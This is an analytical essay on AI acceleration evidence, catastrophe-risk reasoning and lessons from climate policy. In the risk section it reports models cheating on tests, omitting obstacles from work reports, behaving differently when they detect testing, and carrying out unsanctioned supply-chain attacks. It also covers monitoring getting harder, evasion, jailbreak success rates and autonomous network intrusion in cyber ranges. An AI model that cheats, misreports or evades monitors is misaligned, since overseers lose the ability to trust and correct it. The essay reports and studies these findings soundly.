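When data will limit progress is harder to predict. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) compares today's models to a student who has learned from textbooks, which contain what others have already discovered. Scientists and inventors have to collect new observations, and if AI systems had to run real-world experiments to keep improving, progress would slow down. The essay noted in November 2025 that this slowdown had not happened. It may come to some fields long before others, because a computer can set and mark a million new algebra problems overnight, while a drug trial takes years.

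Better algorithms depend partly on researchers, and companies can't keep multiplying their research staff for much longer than they can keep multiplying their chip budgets. The most recent assessment of all these limits comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz quotes. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would significantly hold back progress in the 12 months from October 2026. It was not confident, because its understanding of the limits had changed several times during the study. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public version. METR's assessment also doesn't cover 2028 or 2029, when funding may matter most.

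If AI systems can do the research themselves, the shortage of researchers matters much less.

### How a feedback loop could run away

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said it was handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. If this went far enough, it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help. Anthropic said it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

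Using AI to build better AI does not by itself produce an explosion. METR (2026) describes a paper by two of its researchers and seven other economists that works through simple models of the process, and an even simpler one shows what matters most. Suppose each new model makes research s times as fast, but the next improvement takes h times as much work, because researchers find the easy ideas first. If the first generation takes T₀ months, the one that comes n generations later takes

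$$T_n = T_0 \left(\frac{h}{s}\right)^n$$

If s is 1.5 and h is 1.2, a first generation that takes six months is followed by generations of 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1 months, and an infinite series of generations would take 30 months in total. If s is 1.2 and h is 1.5, the later generations lengthen to 7.5, 9.4 and 11.7 months. AI speeds up its own development in both cases, but progress keeps accelerating only if s stays larger than h.

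Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as the data suggested just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with almost any other technology.

The loop could also stall for lack of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats AI research as the result of two inputs, thinking and computing power for experiments. If these are complements, like flour and ovens in a bakery, adding more of one without the other soon stops helping. A team that spends half its time waiting for experiments can at most double its pace, even if AI agents do everything else instantly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) mentions computing power as a possible limit at OpenAI, along with tasks that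 are hard to automate. Those tasks take up a larger share of researchers' time as agents take over the rest.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached this point and invited METR to check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They interviewed about 15 key staff and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys.

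The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate includes data from three unreleased models. Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest data, was 1.7. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

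METR's range starts lower than the confidence interval because the interval covers only some of the ways the figure could be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. The estimate also depends on which model marks the bend in the line. In a similar calculation in April, Anthropic got a speed-up of 1.9 with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3 with the bend at the next model, Opus 4.6. METR also lists reasons its figure could be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

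METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a big breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Epoch AI's results weaken the argument about breakthroughs, because they suggest that a single change of method in 2024 made progress faster for well over a year.

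In informal Slack polls, staff members estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and one person's faster coding doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Interviewees said that AI mostly helped human researchers and rarely made contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

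Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team as well.

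The conclusion deserves some extra weight because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's researchers initially thought a substantial acceleration was unlikely. But the public evidence for the acceleration is much stronger than the public evidence for METR's explanation of it.

### A smaller change at OpenAI

If AI agents were the main cause of the speed-up at Anthropic, we would expect a similar one at OpenAI, where researchers also use agents heavily. OpenAI published its own figures on 18 November. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch's index. That is about 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch reports for the best models since late 2024. The increase at Anthropic was 90 per cent.

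OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. When the company asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. Someone who would accept that trade thinks 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without them, which means agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. By October the typical researcher was running 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work every day, 11 times as much as in May. TechRadar points out that such figures don't by themselves show that science is moving faster.

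Most of the important ideas still came from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's researchers named the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

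The gap between the companies has several possible explanations. Agent use at OpenAI rose so recently that many of its benefits may not have reached a finished model by October. The comparisons also start at different times. Epoch's 14 points a year cover a period when reasoning models had already sped up progress, while METR's baseline for Anthropic begins in March 2024, before those models arrived. After Anthropic's scores jumped in the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company had been behind on the index and might have caught up. It might also have used an unusually large amount of computing power, since Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be about five times the size of its predecessor, and a company can't repeat such a jump every few months.

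Other critics attribute more of the trend to spending. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that some sceptics criticised the lack of public evidence in METR's study, while others noticed that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano likewise argue that increases in spending and other inputs explain much of the change.

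Steady increases in computing power were already producing steady growth in capabilities, so computing power can explain the acceleration only if it began to increase faster. METR says that the computing power used for training did not. But companies also buy computing power to run experiments and agents. At OpenAI's list prices, the typical researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, or about $600,000 over a working year, which could pay for another researcher. Attributing the acceleration to AI is therefore partly the same as attributing it to spending. If the acceleration depends on buying more agent time every month, it will weaken when budgets stop growing, unless agents become cheaper or better fast enough to compensate.

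Better evidence should arrive fairly soon. Anthropic has promised its own analysis, and OpenAI will have built its next models with months of heavy agent use. If OpenAI's rate stays near 16 points a year, METR's explanation will look much less convincing. If it climbs towards 25, it will be hard to argue that Anthropic was only catching up.

### How good have the forecasts been?

Forecasters, including those who worry about AI, have recently tended to underestimate its progress on benchmarks. Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expected benchmark trends to slow down if they changed at all. The trends sped up instead, to a degree Daniel Kokotajlo had considered only about 4 per cent likely. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and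 that he could be the next to do so.

Some sceptics have also changed their views. François Chollet, a long-time critic of language models, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test for the kind of reasoning he thought these models lacked. In February 2026, after a Google model got the top score on the second version of the test, he said he expected AGI in about 2030, according to Alberto.

For decades, people have predicted human-level AI too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly 40. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. These failures don't discredit the recent successes in predicting test scores, because people can predict scores well and still be wrong about what they will lead to, as the Deep Blue example shows.

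Assessments of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, are split in the same way. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, calculates that if METR's estimates are right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the scenario. His calculation uses the disputed 80 per cent, and he is assessing his own work. Naam compares the scenario with records from inside OpenAI and finds that it greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. An overall grade would depend on how much weight we give each measure.

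### When, and what exactly would arrive?

After METR's study, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. Mowshowitz explains that the project uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher can take over AI research but may be worse than people at other things, while a Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate all white-collar work. The project's forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give the Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

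Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030. Changing it by three years was not necessarily a mistake, since METR's study was important news. But the study was the biggest influence on the new forecast, and much of the evidence behind it is secret. If AI is responsible for far less of the speed-up than METR thinks, the date should move some of the way back towards 2030. Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and he warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

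Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to forecast AI at Epoch, expect AGI to take much longer. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with Patel, they put it in 2045 or later and rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion. Besiroglu compared the idea to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities, and he expects AI to transform the economy through a similar mixture. His argument is more persuasive about the whole economy than about a few AI companies, where the product and the tool for making it are both software.

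The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts also gave a later date, 2042, for the harder milestone of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those tasks include plumbing and surgery, so someone could expect AI to automate office work in 2028 and still agree with the researchers. They answered before most of the recent acceleration, and some would presumably name an earlier year now.

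Forecasts for the next few years will be the easiest to check. Mowshowitz, for example, says that if nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028. But in September Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress, and if companies or governments listen to him, a missed deadline won't show whether the forecasters were wrong.

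## Does greater capability mean greater danger?

If the boldest forecasts are right and AI can do almost all office work by 2028, the economy would be transformed, but we still wouldn't know how many people AI was likely to harm. Greater capability can go along with greater safety. Surgeons, for example, know more ways to kill than most people do, but patients are safer with a skilled surgeon than with an unskilled one.

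To get from a capability trend to a catastrophe, we have to add three claims: that someone could turn the capability to harm on a huge scale, that people or AI systems will do so, and that safeguards will not keep pace. If C means that highly capable systems arrive by some date, and H, U and F stand for the three claims in that order, then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(C) \times P(H \mid C) \times P(U \mid C,H) \times P(F \mid C,H,U)$$

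This is a coarser version of Carlsmith's calculation that also covers misuse. METR's chart is evidence about the first factor only. Suppose it persuades someone to raise P(C) from 30 to 90 per cent. Her estimate of the risk triples, but the level depends on the other factors. If they multiply to one half, the risk rises from 15 to 45 per cent. If they multiply to one in a thousand, it rises from 0.03 to 0.09 per cent. (These figures are illustrative.)

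### Can AI do that much damage?

Hacking is a good place to look for evidence because testers can measure it safely in simulated networks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has adapted METR's time horizons to hacking. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained computer system. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, according to its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It reports 80 per cent horizons and limits models to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task. This limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do.

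In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. If horizons had doubled every 4.7 months from there, they would have reached eight hours in about late summer 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish a new trend, and AISI doesn't claim one.

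AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. A later version finished it in six of ten. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending either range, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

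A harder test followed on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

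The models achieved these results with their safeguards switched off and no security team watching. A setup error also let them reach internal services from the start. Real defenders might well have caught them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, which an attacker facing an alert security team depends on heavily, Astra scored only 52 per cent, up from 51. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

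Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* says that AISI's simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. This is strong evidence that AI could do serious damage, but not that it could kill millions of people.

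Biology would offer a more direct route to mass death, but improved results on biology tests have not yet included a workable plan. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's tests, in which teams wrote reports with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no report had ever scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's next danger threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have crossed it.

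Grace raises a broader doubt about whether intelligence brings power. She argues that people are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and build on them for generations. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. By this argument, we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to invent a superweapon alone. Grace accepts that the argument is much less reassuring about large numbers of AI systems working together. Companies already run thousands of copies of a model at once.

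### Will people or AI systems turn it to harm?

The risk of misuse is easy to establish, because criminals and governments already break into networks and would welcome a cheaper way to do it. It is much less certain whether AI systems would cause harm against their developers' wishes.

Grace thinks a system can work towards a goal without seizing every opportunity to advance it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without trying to acquire money for better insulation. Companies may prefer AI systems that are closer to the thermostat, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in unexpected ways. She also points out that a system needs long-term goals to benefit from long-term power. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time accumulating money. This is a good reason to doubt that every capable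 AI would try to take over the world. However, a system with a short task can still cause harm in order to finish it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Tests of recent models don't show misbehaviour simply rising with capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models cheated to get a better score instead of doing the task. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rates as 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One of OpenAI's strongest models had the lowest rate, which suggests that capability alone doesn't cause cheating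 and that developers' training choices presumably matter a great deal.

In September, however, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with software that other people will install. AISI also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Astra may behave better than its predecessor during ordinary programming but worse during hacking exercises, where bad behaviour does more damage. Part of the increase in attacks could come from greater skill, since a model too weak to mount an attack would look harmless whatever it was inclined to do.

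Low rates of misbehaviour in tests are also harder to trust when models can tell they are being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The new model did about as well as the old one on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean developers are falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder.

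Total misbehaviour can also rise while the rate falls. Agent time per researcher at OpenAI grew 11-fold between May and October. If the number of tasks grew that much while the rate of serious misbehaviour per task halved, there would be five and a half times as much serious misbehaviour in total.

In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reports that OpenAI thought the industry had not solved these problems well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Anthropic, by contrast, rated the misalignment risk from its own Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed, despite his general alarm.

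### Are safeguards keeping pace?

Some safeguards have clearly improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try more than once, though. If ten attempts were independent and nobody closed the account, at least one would succeed against GPT-6 Astra 59 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore needs to catch persistent attackers as well as refuse their requests. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well at first and had to adjust what the model would refuse.

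Monitoring has become more widespread and more difficult. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI models to check it for signs of problems. OpenAI extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model uses tools. But it reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's was even harder to monitor in some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) similarly concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, so it shows more about what Astra can do than about what it tends to do.

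Weaker monitoring also makes Astra's improvement harder to interpret. If monitors caught 80 per cent of one model's serious misbehaviour and 40 per cent of the next model's, the number of flags would halve even if behaviour stayed the same. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI monitors actions as well as reasoning, and Astra did better in other tests of its behaviour. But rising capability may weaken safeguards, so we can't always estimate P(F) separately from P(C).

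A company's safeguards also protect people only while the company controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. AISI found in the summer that these models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. But defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites sceptics who noticed that GPT-5.5's release brought no catastrophe, even though it was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Safeguards, the work of defenders or a lack of serious attempts could each explain that.

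### When is a modest probability enough?

Reducing the risk of a disaster can be worthwhile even if the disaster will probably never happen. The expected loss is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills all eight billion people, and that spending $100 billion on testing, monitoring and security would reduce this to 0.9 per cent. That would save eight million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8 billion), at $12,500 each. By comparison, rich countries often spend millions of dollars to prevent a single road death.

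One worry is that this reasoning could justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers tomorrow to save a trillion lives. However little you believe him, he can promise to save even more lives, until handing over the wallet seems worthwhile.

In the example, the stakes cannot grow like this because only people alive today count. If a government will pay up to $5 million to save a life, a $100 billion programme has to save at least 20,000 lives in expectation. A programme that reduces the risk by a tenth does so only if the risk is above one in 40,000, or 0.0025 per cent. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12 per cent, almost 50 times that threshold. To use this test, a government only has to decide whether the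 risk is above the threshold, which helps if precise probabilities are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor think.

The objection is much stronger if future generations count too. If ten million billion people could live in the future, the same programme would save a million lives in expectation even if the risk were one in a billion. But someone could just as easily imagine a one in a billion chance that the programme itself leads to extinction, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to tell which risk is greater. The case for precaution is therefore more convincing when the probability is large enough to matter without counting future generations.

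The threshold also depends on how well the programme works. If it reduced the risk by only a thousandth instead of the assumed tenth, the threshold would rise to 0.25 per cent, and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent would no longer meet it.

### Precaution can do harm too

Some precautions cost lives as well as money. Suppose a one-year pause in AI development reduced the 1 per cent risk by a tenth, but delayed medical advances that would have saved four million people. It would still be worthwhile, because it would save eight million in expectation. For someone who put the risk at 0.12 per cent, however, the pause would save only about a million. She could consistently pay for the testing programme and oppose the pause. (The medical figure is also invented, and a real pause could save more or fewer lives.)

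Precautions could also create a different danger by giving a few companies or governments control of the most powerful systems. In the example, the pause lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If it raised the risk of a permanent dictatorship by the same amount, someone who considered the two outcomes equally bad would see no gain from it. According to Batabyal's summary in *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to keeping powerful AI in few hands (non-proliferation) because it concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They prefer to spread defences across society.

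Haigh's advice to British organisations fits their approach. He wants them to fix vulnerabilities within hours, watch continuously for intruders, keep tested backups and take systems offline if nobody can maintain them. These measures would help against human criminals even if AI never tried to take over anything. They cannot solve misalignment, but they would make it harder for a misaligned system to break into other networks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* warns that governments which fail to invest in resilience may later have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. If so, people who dislike drastic regulation have a reason to want modest precautions early.

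### What the trend justifies by itself

Rapid growth in capability is enough reason to prepare and investigate, even for someone undecided about the three other claims. Testing models, reporting incidents and improving security are a small burden compared with the possible loss, and they take time to organise. Investigation is especially useful because it can change estimates that the trend alone can't settle. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of Zero Energy and start models both outside and inside the network, which should show whether they can break into it as well as move around within it.

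The trend does not establish a high probability of catastrophe. That claim needs evidence about how AI systems behave and whether people can stop them, and so far the evidence is mixed. If Haigh is right about open models, anyone may be able to download a system as capable as Astra in about a year. That leaves only about a year to find out beforehand how such systems perform against a network that people are defending.

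## Is AGI risk being recognised late, as climate risk was?

In 1979 a group of scientists published an estimate of global warming that still looks about right, but it took another 36 years for almost every government to agree on a limit. People who worry about AGI often cite this history. They think the warning signs are already clear, that most people are again slow to accept them, and that AI will leave much less time to respond.

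### From Keeling to Paris

In the early twentieth century, some scientists suspected that burning coal and oil was adding carbon dioxide to the air, but they had only a few measurements that varied widely. Charles David Keeling, an American researcher, built a more precise instrument. According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *The Early Keeling Curve*, he measured about 310 parts per million every afternoon in places as different as a rainforest and a mountain forest. In March 1958, his analyser on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, recorded 313 parts per million on its first day. The level fell every summer as plants grew and rose again every winter, but each year's average was higher than the last. Keeling published the rise in 1960.

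By 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's scientific advisers had worked out that only about half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stayed in the air. This ruled out a natural cause for the rise in carbon dioxide, because if the oceans and forests had been releasing more than they absorbed, the air would have gained more than people emitted. But the advisers needed better models and more powerful computers before they could say how much the planet would warm, as the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2015) recounts.

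In July 1979 nine scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to assess existing climate models. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues (1979) estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth's surface by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. They looked for any overlooked effect that could make the warming negligible and found none. They also said that the oceans, by absorbing heat, could delay the warming by several decades, so a large change might already be inevitable by the time anyone could see it. In the foreword, the meteorologist Verner Suomi warned that a wait-and-see policy "may mean waiting until it is too late."

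Nine years later, on 23 June 1988, James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, and that he could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence" (Hansen, 1988, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*). Discover's *Endless Summer* reports that he put that confidence at 99 per cent while other scientists were still hedging. Politicians reacted quickly at first. Within weeks, according to Craig (2008) in Columbia University's magazine, members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, and George H. W. Bush had promised to mobilise other countries.

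The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations had set up to assess the science, published its first report in 1990. Its scientists were certain that emissions would warm the planet, but thought the warming so far might be natural and that it could take a decade or more to be sure. In 1992 governments agreed on the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. They promised to prevent dangerous interference with the climate and accepted that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone action, but the convention set no binding limits on emissions. In Paris in 2015, almost all governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C, with each country choosing its own emissions target. Between the first IPCC report and the Paris Agreement, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by more than half.

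The scientific and political delays over climate change had different causes. Scientists needed about 20 years to get from Keeling's measurements of rising carbon dioxide to a usable estimate of the warming, and at least another decade to agree that they had detected it. Much of that time was unavoidable, because they had to build the models and wait for the warming to exceed the climate's natural variation. Governments had an authoritative estimate from 1979 and a treaty from 1992, so ignorance explains less of their delay over time. Refusing to forecast the warming was careful for an adviser in 1965, but a minister who still refused in 2005 was ignoring the evidence.

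Anyone who says AGI risk is following the same path therefore needs to say which delay they mean. If researchers still don't know how large the danger is, the situation resembles 1965, and the remedy is more research. It resembles the decades after 1979 only if researchers already know how large the danger is.

### How accurate were the early forecasts?

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with what happened, four predicted too much warming and three too little. The 1970s projections are particularly impressive because many people at the time thought the world had been cooling for decades.

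A temperature forecast can fail because the scientist misunderstood the climate or because people emitted more or less than the scientist assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed for a given amount of extra heating:

$$\text{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = F_{2x} \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

Here ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the extra heating from human activity, and F₂ₓ is the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. The result is the warming that a doubling would imply, regardless of actual emissions. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

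In Hansen's 1988 forecast, the scenario he considered most plausible overestimated warming by about 54 per cent, and critics have often used this against him. But the scenario assumed that heating from human activity would increase 27 per cent faster than it did. Correcting for this (1.54 divided by 1.27) leaves an error of about 21 per cent in how strongly his model responded to the heating, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. Climate scientists at RealClimate (2018) similarly estimate that 3.6°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide would have fitted better than the 4.2°C in Hansen's model. They also think he was right to say in 1988 that scientists had detected the warming.

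Forecasters did worse when they had to predict what people would do. Most of the projections overestimated future carbon dioxide levels, and some had the level rising twice as fast as it did. Charney and colleagues calculated that carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4 per cent a year, as it had until a few years earlier, and that growth of 2 per cent would delay this by 15 to 20 years. In 2026 the level is around 430 parts per million, about halfway between the nineteenth-century level of 290 and double that.

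So the physics has held up better than the extrapolated trend. This is a problem for people who compare AI with climate change, because the main argument for concern about AGI extrapolates a trend without anything as reliable as the physics to support it. They can reply that the error in the trend meant the warming would come later than predicted, not that it wouldn't come, and that a longer doubling time would likewise only delay a given level of AI capability.

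### What Exxon's scientists predicted

ExxonMobil had good forecasts too. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal company documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 forecasts of global temperature. Ten of the 16 (63 per cent) were consistent with the temperatures observed later, or ten of 12 (83 per cent) if each graph or table counts only once. On average, the forecasts showed 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which matches those of academic and government scientists.

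Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, on which a perfect forecast scores 100 per cent and one no better than predicting no change scores zero. Forecasts from models that Exxon's own scientists built or ran averaged 72 per cent, while Hansen's three scenarios scored between 38 and 66 per cent. Exxon's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years.

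In 2000, the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In 2005 he told a television interviewer that the science could not show whether people were causing the warming.

Two of the three researchers have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in those companies. This is a reason to check their work, which others can do because the researchers used public documents and followed the method of Hausfather and colleagues. Exxon told the public that nobody could know something its own scientists had calculated rather well. Calling this knowledge "secret" would be misleading, because five of the 12 documents were published papers, some of the forecasts came from outside scientists, and Exxon was not alone in making the discovery.

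### Who compares AI with climate change?

In October 2023, shortly before the first international summit on AI safety, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI. He wanted a body like the IPCC to assess the risks. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, is probably the closest thing so far, although it has far less settled science to draw on than the IPCC does.

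Field uses the comparison with climate risk to explain why he surveyed sceptical experts. He writes that climate scepticism delayed policy and that scepticism about AI safety "could be catastrophic", but also warns that undue alarm could make us miss opportunities. He doesn't infer from the climate sceptics' error that the sceptics in his survey are wrong.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a lesson for AI policy from fossil fuels. If outsiders had assessed the risks, oil companies would have had less to gain from stressing uncertainty, and those that innovated responsibly could have benefited. The report also recommends using simulations, not only evidence of past harm, because climate models gave useful warnings before the damage was visible.

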